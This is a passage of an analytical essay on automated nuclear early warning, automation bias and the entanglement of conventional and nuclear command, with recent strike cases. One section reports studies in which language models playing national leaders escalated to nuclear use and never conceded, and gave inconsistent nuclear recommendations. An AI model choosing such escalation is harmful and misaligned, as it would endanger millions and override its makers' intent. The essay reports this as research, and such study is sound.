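The crisis figure of 91 per cent is the best argument for a system that leaders switch on only when war seems close. But about one alarm in eleven would still be false, and an automatic launch on that alarm would start a nuclear war. The figure also holds only if a crisis makes attacks more likely without making false alarms more likely. That is doubtful, because forces on both sides would be moving, and a warning crew could mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. If false alarms became ten times as common, only about half of alarms would be real.

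Another difficulty is that someone has to supply *b*. A leader who switches on an automatic system is in effect declaring that an attack has become likely. If the leader is wrong about the enemy's intentions, even good sensors will not correct the mistake.

#### When a second sensor helps

Adding a second sensor can help more than almost any improvement to the first. If both have the error rates above and their errors are unrelated, they will both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Even in peacetime, an alarm from both would be real about 99 per cent of the time. Requiring both sensors to agree would raise the share of attacks missed only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

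Almost all of this benefit depends on the sensors' errors being unrelated. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, the chance that a joint alarm is real falls from 99 per cent to 9 per cent. If every false alarm appears on both, the second sensor adds nothing.

American warning crews want a satellite and a radar to agree. The Soviet Union fixed the fault behind the 1983 alarm in a similar way, by checking reports from its Oko satellites against a satellite in a different orbit. Sunlight that dazzles one satellite is unlikely to dazzle another at a different angle at the same moment.

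Sources can also share errors that arise after the sensors collect their data. In 1979 the sensors worked correctly, and the false attack came from the computer that processed their data. Two displays connected to that computer would both have shown the attack. The same objection applies to Lowther and McGiffin's idea of having several algorithms check one another. Algorithms of different design may avoid one another's programming mistakes, but if they all receive the same bad data, they may well all be wrong.

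### What testing cannot settle

The error rates above are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, its owner would need to run it for about 30,000 days (82 years) without one. Engineers can speed up testing by replaying old sensor data, but those data include only the kinds of problems that have already occurred, such as clouds, moonrises and broken chips.

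The detection rate is even harder to estimate. Rocket tests and space launches provide real examples of missiles in flight, but engineers can only simulate a large attack. Horowitz warns that training an algorithm on simulations increases the risk of a hidden flaw. A simulated attack also reflects its designer's assumptions about what the enemy would do, and the enemy has a strong incentive to act differently.

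Horowitz notes that adversaries or third parties might also hack an early-warning algorithm or feed it false signals. A rival might do this to hide an attack, while a third country or a terrorist group might fake one to make two nuclear powers fight each other. Deliberate interference also undermines the calculation for two sensors, because faults in a satellite and a radar may be unrelated, but a competent attacker would try to deceive both at once.

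The owner of even a well-tested system must choose how sensitive to make it. Suppose that lowering the alarm threshold raises the share of attacks detected from 99 to 99.9 per cent but makes false alarms ten times as common. This would add about 100 false alarms for every additional attack detected in the crisis example, and about 100,000 in peacetime. A government that can retaliate from submarines has little reason to accept that trade-off, though a more vulnerable one might.

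### The case for better warning software

The optimists have a good reply, which Horowitz sets out. Armed forces test their systems before relying on them. People make fatal errors in war when they are exhausted, frightened, angry or badly trained, and a good algorithm might make fewer. Faster recognition of a launch could also give a leader back some of the minutes that faster missiles have taken away, making the leader more likely to deliberate instead of acting on a first impression.

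The arithmetic supports part of this. If better software cut false alarms tenfold, to one in 100,000 days, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1 to 9 per cent in peacetime and from 91 to 99 per cent in a crisis. The false warnings caused by a faulty computer chip in 1980 show why fewer false alarms would be an improvement.

Automation would probably save less time than it seems. Software might shorten the roughly seven minutes of conferences and briefings, but it cannot shorten the ten-minute wait for radar confirmation. It might also make the satellite data so convincing that a president would act without waiting for the radar, but the president would then lose the independent check that makes an alarm credible.

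This is a case for giving a person better information. It does not show that the person is unnecessary, and Horowitz does not claim that it does. The benefit also depends on the government using the time saved to make the decision, when it could just as easily use faster warning to launch faster.

### Whether people would catch the errors

Even if a person remains in charge, they may not notice an error. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a monitoring task on their own with people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. In the passage that Horowitz quotes, they report that the people without the aid did better. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them (errors of omission) and followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct (errors of commission). In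 a warning centre, such errors could mean missing an attack or believing in one that was not there.

People can rely too much on a machine, and greater reliability can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Petrov doubted Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, partly because it was new. An officer whose system had been right every day for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it and hardly any practice in doing so.

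Crews may trust better software more, which could cancel its benefit. Suppose a system gives one false alarm every 10,000 days and its crew catches 99 per cent of them. An improved system gives one every 100,000 days, but its crew trusts it more and catches only 90 per cent. In both cases, one false alarm gets past the crew every million days on average. These numbers are invented, but anyone who relies on a human check has to show that it remains effective as the machine improves.

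#### Patriot crews and aircraft spotters

The clearest military example comes from the Iraq war of 2003, when American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two friendly-fire accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. The operators' organisation had therefore more or less decided already to trust the machine, and training one operator to be sceptical would not have changed that.

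Crews can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A rule that people should always override the machine when in doubt would not have prevented the shootdown.

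Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries to find out who trusts machines too much. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had either seven or ten seconds for each of ten images, some partly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

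People who knew almost nothing about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a little more knowledge and experience and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well while practising.

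The curve measures how often people changed their minds, which is not quite the same as trusting a machine too much. The advice was right about half the time, so some of those who switched were correcting a mistake. The range from 16 to 25 per cent is also fairly narrow.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as that group. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where anyone could have checked the answer against a guide, the public followed wrong advice 9 per cent of the time.

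Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets resisted the machine mostly because they were better at recognising aircraft. They were right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds. The public were right in only 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

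This matters for nuclear warning because nobody can practise on real attacks and learn to recognise them unaided. The cadets' respect for testing is sensible in general, but it is not entirely reassuring here either. A nuclear warning system would come with the strongest assurances of testing its makers could give, and those assurances would be just as strong when the system was wrong.

#### VRYAN and the data people choose

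People can also spoil a machine's output before they can check it, as Soviet intelligence officers did when they gave the VRYAN program reports that matched their leaders' beliefs. The officers' orders encouraged this. In a speech that the National Security Archive found in the Ukrainian KGB archives, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, said that the agency's "main objective" was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". An officer with those orders risks far more by leaving out an ominous report than by including a worthless one. The threshold for an alarm was therefore low before any data reached the computer.

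VRYAN's output looked like a second sensor, but it shared nearly all its errors with the first, the leadership's own fear. It could also have inflated *b*, the estimate in the earlier arithmetic of how likely an attack was before any alarm. If such a program had persuaded leaders that an attack was near, they would have taken a false alarm from the satellites as confirmation.

#### Whether trust settles at the right level

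Horowitz argues that trust in a new technology tends to pass through three stages. At first, people expect more from it than it can do, and automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. After some disappointments, they trust it less than they should, even though it has been improving. Horowitz calls this the trust gap. With enough knowledge and experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which he calls calibration.

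Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In a warning centre, a trust gap could lead officers to ignore good software that would have exposed a false alarm. He adds that a small trust gap might be useful, because a little unjustified doubt guards against automation bias.

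The model is plausible for rifles, which soldiers fire every day, but it is harder to see how anyone would calibrate their trust in a nuclear warning system. People learn how far to trust a machine by seeing when it is right or wrong. A warning crew sees thousands of quiet days, perhaps one or two false alarms in a career, and no real attacks. The crew mostly learns from the quiet days that the system is dependable. Training with simulated faults would help and is probably the best remedy available, but it calibrates people only to the faults the trainers thought of.

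Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when a state is enthusiastic enough about an algorithm to deploy it but serious safety problems remain. He also expects younger officers, who have grown up with algorithms, to judge them better. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason for caution about that, because it suggests that a little familiarity can be worse than none.

### Whether the machine would choose what its makers wanted

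A system that only raises an alarm does not have to choose a response. Some states might want more, such as a recommendation, and language models are the obvious candidates because they can read a situation described in words. Researchers have tested them in imaginary crises for several years. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a war game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now very old, but two studies from 2026 used much better ones.

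#### Twenty-one simulated wars

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The thirty possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

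Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The program reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

Eight of the thirty actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

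GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. In open-ended games it was cautious, lost every game against the other models, and crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games and crossed that threshold in every game. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it almost too restrained. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

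The 95 per cent figure may include some games without any nuclear explosion. Payne counts an action as tactical use or worse if it ranks at or above a certain point on a numerical scale, which the models could not see, and a threat of strategic attack ranks above that point. The models were also playing the parts of leaders, one of whom the instructions described as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Human players of the same game might also have been more aggressive than usual, but the study had none for comparison.

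#### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one option from a short list. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

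The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of the escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

The answers were also unstable. All five agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

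The choice of country mattered more than the added sentences, which said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike. In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent of the time when advising the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most about eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because the countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate.

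Some of the instability came from the experiment's design. Jensen and colleagues ran the models with a setting that makes answers vary, and they shuffled the options each time. An operator could turn the variation down and get the same answer to the same prompt, but this would only hide how close the decision was. For example, an operator who asked once would not see that a model recommends a nuclear threat just three times out of five.

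Payne found nuclear use in nearly every game, while Jensen and colleagues found it in hardly any answers. The gap is partly due to counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Each of Payne's games had two players and about sixteen turns, or some thirty-one decisions in all. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from what the models faced. In Payne's games they had an opponent who was also escalating, territory to lose and a contest to win, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked only a single question. A real crisis has features of both kinds of test.

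#### How consistent are current models?

Models have improved since these tests. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) recently measured their consistency with *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built it in May and June 2026 from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. In results published that November, the five best of eighteen models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers by all the models.

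Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble for models, so these are harder for them than ordinary easy questions. The questions also have nothing to do with missiles, and a warning system would use specialised software instead of a general language model. Even so, an error rate of 2 to 4 per cent on simple questions is 200 to 400 times the one in 10,000 assumed in the example above, and that lower rate still made nearly every peacetime alarm false.

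#### A system with only one rule

Simulated crises show what a model tends to do when it can choose among thirty options. A dead hand system would have a single rule, such as Perimeter's sensor trigger, so the simulations are poor evidence about whether it would follow that rule. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

They are better evidence about models used as advisers. If a leader asks a model for options during a crisis, the country's name, a deadline or chance might affect whether a nuclear threat is on the list. They would also matter if a language model had to judge whether the rule's condition was true. Applying a condition such as "the leadership is gone" takes interpretation, and Jensen's models gave varying answers even when the facts were the same.

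Ordinary code would follow a fixed rule much more faithfully than a language model would, but the rule might not express what its makers meant. Eisenhower's instructions treated a complete loss of contact with Washington as evidence of an attack, but officers at Pacific Command in Hawaii lost contact almost every day and knew that it usually meant nothing. A computer following the same instructions would have treated each loss of contact as an attack, unless a programmer had accounted for failures in the telephone lines.

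## How conventional attacks can disable or appear to target nuclear command

Cold War warning systems reported harmless events as nuclear attacks. In a war between nuclear powers, a conventional attack could cause the same confusion. For example, if one country bombed a radar that its enemy also used to detect nuclear missiles, the enemy would have to guess whether a nuclear strike was coming.

An attacker who only wants to win a conventional war can also damage the opponent's ability to conduct nuclear operations. James Acton, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "incidental attack" in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018). The risk exists because nuclear and conventional forces are entangled.

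### Shared systems, shared bases and exposed command posts

Some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional missions. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles and also alert defences against conventional ones. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. An opponent therefore has a conventional military reason to destroy either system. According to *On the Radar*, nuclear and conventional warning were largely separate until about 1990. Missiles can also have both roles. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) report in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that China's intermediate-range DF-26 comes in a single version that can carry either kind of warhead.

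Nuclear and conventional forces may also share a base. Russia keeps missile submarines in the same ports as ordinary warships, and strategic bombers on the same airfields as other aircraft. Acton, Arbatov and colleagues (2017), in *Entanglement*, attribute this to economy and administrative convenience. Protection was not China's original reason for mixing its forces either, but China has since found that an enemy may hesitate to bomb a base that might hold nuclear missiles, and it is now reluctant to separate them.

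Entanglement also includes the exposure of nuclear command to non-nuclear weapons, such as precision missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber attacks. A command post can be entangled in this sense even if it has no conventional role. Acton adds that digital equipment has made cyber interference possible, and that funding cuts have left the American system with fewer backups.

Bahney and Péczeli, in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, argue that command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces are the most dangerous kind of entanglement. American, Russian and Chinese doctrines all call for attacks on command systems in a conventional war, so the shared ones would be in danger from the start. By contrast, the major powers have had dual-purpose aircraft and shared bases for decades without nuclear escalation. Attacks on satellites and computer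 networks are especially tempting early in a crisis because the public does not see them, they may be reversible, and they need not kill anyone. Most players in the war game by Schneider and colleagues chose such attacks.

### Three routes to escalation

#### Crisis instability

A government that fears losing its nuclear forces may take risks to save them. Suppose the United States and China are at war over Taiwan. American missiles hit the command posts of China's conventional missile brigades, and some of these posts also handle orders for nuclear brigades. China's leaders lose contact with part of their nuclear force and cannot tell whether the United States intended this. To protect what is left, they move mobile nuclear missiles out of their garrisons. American satellites detect the movement, and officials in Washington wonder whether China is about to launch. Both sides consider their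 own actions defensive, but each now has more reason to think the other is preparing for nuclear war.

The Pentagon accepts part of this argument. Its 2019 report on Chinese military power, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, said attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures".

An attacker can create the same fear without striking a command post. China could not tell whether an American anti-submarine operation was aimed at its attack submarines or at those carrying nuclear missiles. American forces might also destroy DF-26 missiles they believed were conventional but that turned out to have nuclear warheads, an example Acton gives in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

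In the 2017 volume by Acton and colleagues, the Russian contributors write that Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles if it lost its early-warning satellites. It would probably wait to launch the missiles until ground radars confirmed an attack or an enemy destroyed those radars. This is dangerous if the enemy has a reason to destroy the radars in a conventional war, because their loss would count as confirmation of an attack, much as lost communications did under Eisenhower's instructions.

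Losing a radar also makes the remaining warning less reliable. With the crisis figures used earlier, about one alarm in eleven would be false if it came from a satellite alone, compared with about one in 100,000 if a satellite and a radar with unrelated errors both had to report it. An incidental attack can therefore make leaders more afraid of a nuclear strike while removing their best means of checking for one.

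#### Misinterpreted warning

The victim may also interpret a conventional attack as preparation for nuclear use, even if its nuclear forces are safe. Suppose Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences intercept most of them. Russia then attacks the American early-warning system to get more missiles through. But the same system would help to defend the United States against a small nuclear strike, so American leaders might conclude that Russia was preparing to launch one.

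#### The damage-limitation window

American strategy aims to limit the damage the United States would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch and intercepting some of the rest. This requires satellites and other sensors that can find mobile missiles and guide interceptors. If China began to disable those satellites during a conventional war, Washington might not expect a nuclear strike but still fear that, if the war turned nuclear a week later, it would be too late to limit the damage. That fear would give it a reason to act while it still could.

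This fear doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. If China convinced Washington that it had attacked the satellites only to win the conventional war, the risk of a misinterpreted warning would largely disappear, but the satellites would still be disabled.

Acton thinks the United States might use nuclear weapons in either situation, probably in a limited way to frighten the opponent into backing down. He considers other responses more likely, such as nuclear threats or conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia. These could still widen a war that both sides had been trying to limit.

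### What autonomy adds

Autonomous weapons make such attacks possible for more states, at longer range and at lower cost. A government may also take more risks with a machine than with a crew. Acton, Li and Zhao expect uncrewed underwater vehicles to operate more aggressively than crewed submarines, which could make China more afraid for its missile submarines.

Longer-range weapons also create new reasons to attack. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives the example of conventional hypersonic gliders, which would be hard for most ground radars to detect. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed such gliders, it would gain a conventional reason to attack Russia's early-warning satellites, which had previously played little or no part in conventional war.

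Target recognition software usually classifies an object by its appearance, but a command post is nuclear because of the orders that pass through it. A truck with antennas that directs air defences may look the same as one that relays nuclear launch orders. People can make this mistake too, but an analyst can check other intelligence and leave a doubtful target alone. A drone that has lost its radio link and is programmed to attack anything resembling a command vehicle can do neither. Its programmers could give it a list of protected sites, but this would protect only fixed sites that the attacker knows about.

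Cyber operations raise the same problem. American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for disabling a missile before it takes off. Chinese experts believe that the United States is exploring cyber weapons for this purpose, against both missiles and the systems that command them. Such weapons require constant probing of the other side's networks in peacetime. If China discovered an intrusion, it might not be able to tell whether the code was meant to collect information or to disable something. Code that spreads by itself makes this worse because it may reach a nuclear network that the people who released it never meant to enter.

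It is hard to say how likely a cyber attack on nuclear command is to succeed. Russian specialists writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017) thought that the command systems of nuclear forces were isolated and probably not vulnerable to one. They worried more about the radio links that control early-warning satellites. Disabling these links, or using them to create a false warning, could start an accidental nuclear war.

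Autonomy also makes it harder to know whether anyone ordered a strike. If a drone hit a nuclear command post because its software had confused two kinds of vehicle, the attacker could truthfully call it an accident. But a government that had ordered the strike would also have strong reason to call it an accident. The victim would probably have to respond before anyone could examine the software, and might treat an accidental attack as a deliberate one.

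### Attacks in recent wars

#### Russian warning radars, 2024

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two sites in Russia's early-warning network. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that the first attack damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. The second attacked site was at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

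A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the radars at Armavir and Orsk monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. This is partly plausible for Armavir. Acton (2024) calculated in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that the Armavir radar could probably detect some of the American-supplied ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea. But it covered only a small part of the war zone, and those missiles were already getting through. Orsk was too far away to help Russia in Ukraine. An American official said that neither site had supported the war.

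People had chosen the drones' targets, which were large installations at known positions, so the drones needed coordinates and a way to navigate but not the ability to choose a target. Although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, it damaged part of a system that Russia uses to watch for an American nuclear attack.

The United States officially told Ukraine it was concerned. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent Ukraine's attacks. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that Washington had known about them or even directed them. This was a mild form of misinterpreted warning, because Russian officials attributed a Ukrainian attack to the one country that could have followed it with a large nuclear strike. Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response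 to a non-nuclear attack on nuclear command, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

Ukraine has continued to attack other kinds of radar. In April 2026 a Ukrainian drone brigade said it had destroyed a Nebo-M, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian military reports strikes on Mi-28 and Mi-17 helicopters in Voronezh Region* (2026). The Nebo-M is a mobile radar that can detect aircraft at up to 600 kilometres and ballistic targets at up to about 1,500. It is clearly useful in the conventional war, but its range shows why air-defence radars can be hard to distinguish from missile-warning radars.

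#### Russian bombers, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia over eighteen months. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers, which fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine and also form part of Russia's nuclear forces.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American assessments cited in *Ukrainian Operation Spider's Web* put the number at 20, 10 of which were destroyed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* counts about 65 Russian bombers with a nuclear role and calls the loss of 11 or more a substantial challenge for that force. But bombers are the smallest part of Russia's nuclear arsenal, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautioned against exaggerating the effect. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it had no reason to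 doubt that it could retaliate.

Accounts of the drones' autonomy differ. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025) describes 117 remote-controlled drones flown by operators miles away. The Soufan Center's *Is Ukraine’s Drone Attack a Turning Point in the War?* (2025) calls them "AI-enhanced" and "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions can be true if people flew the drones and software helped with navigation or the final approach. Either way, people had picked the airbases and the types of aircraft long before the attack. Russia responded with conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukraine.

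#### Nur Khan air base, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan is a better test because both have nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the strikes began a four-day conflict in which India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time and both sides attacked with drones.

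Early on 10 May, Indian missiles and drones attacked several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), an Indian think tank, describes the targets at Nur Khan and another base as command facilities, and says their loss made further Pakistani air operations untenable. That is a conventional motive for the attack, but Nur Khan is also close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. An American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command, according to The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025).

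The same day, Nukta's *Pakistan summons top nuclear body amid escalation with India* reported that the prime minister had convened the National Command Authority, a move an analyst called a "soft nuclear signal". The defence minister denied that the authority had met. Senior American officials were already trying to calm the crisis, and *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) reports that the strike on Nur Khan particularly alarmed them. A ceasefire followed that afternoon. The Stimson Center found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan.

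An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos cruise missile approaching Nur Khan had a nuclear warhead, according to Outlook India's *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*. A BrahMos flies at nearly a kilometre a second, so this would be the last 30 to 45 kilometres of its flight. The adviser had a political interest in making India look reckless, but the figure is plausible. That is too little time for any leader to order a launch, but an automated system could have responded before the explosion showed that the warhead was conventional.

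People chose the target, and the missile guided itself there. Even when an attacker chooses a target carefully, the other side may not understand the choice, and Pakistan could not tell which nearby building India had meant to spare.

#### Iran's leadership, 2026

In the war that began on 28 February 2026, Israel's first strike used conventional weapons and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, together with the defence minister, the leader of the armed forces and other senior commanders. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), Israel had been tracking the meetings of Khamenei's inner circle for much of the past year. An AI system helped to find the leaders by searching data from sources such as hacked street cameras and payment systems for clues to their movements. People planned the strike and moved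 it forward when they learned that the meeting would be in the morning, and fighter jets fired the missiles. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war cannot show how a nuclear state would respond to an attack on its leaders.

Iran also made the attack easier. Its leaders met above ground although they had bunkers beneath the compound. The government had routed the country's communications through central hubs so that it could cut off the internet, and these hubs gave Israel a good place to intercept messages from the leaders' guards and relatives.

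The attack did not stop Iran from retaliating. George and Ledur report in *How Iran's regime maintains its grip on power despite devastating losses* that Iranian strikes on Israel, Qatar and Bahrain began within hours. Iran had named several replacements for each key figure. Its foreign minister said that military units were "isolated" and acting on "general instructions given to them in advance". Iran had delegated conventional retaliation to people, and this worked without a dead hand system.

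But delegation made the retaliation harder to control. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) took the inconsistent attacks on 1 March as a sign of disrupted command. Iran also hit a port in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Analysts cited in bne IntelliNews' *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine* suspected that a regional command had acted on its advance instructions without consulting anyone. That is speculation, but outsiders could not readily tell who had ordered the strike. Confusion about who ordered a nuclear strike would be far more dangerous.

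Israel, the attacker, had also delegated. According to Lawfare, heads of government used to decide case by case whether to kill a leader, but Israel made these killings a standing programme with authority given in advance. If a nuclear power ran such a programme against another, an officer working through a list could end up making a decision that might start a nuclear war.

Iran's experience supports one premise of the argument for automated retaliation, that an enemy could kill a country's leaders in a first strike. But it weakens the conclusion that only a machine could then retaliate. Iran's example is less reassuring for a state that expects a nuclear attack, which would destroy far more of the command system.

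### What the absence of nuclear escalation shows

None of the three attacks on nuclear-armed states led to nuclear use. This shows that an attack on a warning radar, a bomber base or a site near a nuclear headquarters does not always start a nuclear war, even when the victim's doctrine allows a nuclear response. But three cases can rule out only very large risks. If each attack had carried a one-in-four chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 42 per cent chance that none of the three led to it. It would take about 300 similar attacks without nuclear use to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk per attack was below 1 per cent.

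The cases were also milder than the ones that worry Acton. Ukraine could not have followed its attacks with a nuclear strike, and India and Pakistan fought for only four days. Major nuclear powers have never fought a long conventional war in which each side destroyed the other's satellites and command posts.

#### The case against the theory

Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* that the danger is exaggerated. They say most theories of entanglement wrongly assume that a state will use its nuclear weapons if it fears losing them. A threatened government can instead surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or move its missiles into tunnels. Launching a nuclear attack on an opponent that can retaliate is nearly always worse than any of these, because it invites the strike the government was trying to avoid.

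They also doubt that a state would have time to launch in response to a dual-purpose aircraft. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, detected 100 kilometres away, would arrive in six minutes. In that time, the state under attack would have to identify the bomber, reach its own leaders, make a decision and send the order. If the bomber then dropped conventional bombs or nothing at all, the reason for a nuclear response would be gone.

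History gives them some support. Soviet pilots fought nuclear-capable American bombers during the Korean War. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991 American and allied forces destroyed much of Iraq's command system, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. In January 2026, during the war in Ukraine, Russia fired its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile with a conventional payload for the second time, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ukrainian drone attack in Russia kills 1* (2026) reported, and nobody responded as if it were a nuclear attack.

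Kroenig and Massa even suggest that entanglement can help keep the peace. Dual-purpose missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder, and an enemy may leave shared systems alone for fear of escalation. The second benefit requires the enemy to believe that attacking shared systems is dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the advice that the United States can safely keep targeting them.

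#### Acton's reasons for concern

Acton agrees with part of this. He wrote in 2024 that nuclear use would be a disproportionate response to the radar attacks, and therefore unlikely. He thought Russia might not respond at all, but could raise the alert level of its forces or make more nuclear threats to deter further attacks. Acton fears that the other side would misread several of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa list, such as nuclear alerts and the movement of mobile missiles. They therefore disagree more about what happens after both sides have taken precautions than about whether a leader would calmly choose nuclear war.

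The objection to "use it or lose it" is also weaker against Acton's two other routes to escalation. In those, the victim is the United States, whose nuclear forces are secure. It might escalate because it expects a nuclear attack or wants to limit the damage from a later one.

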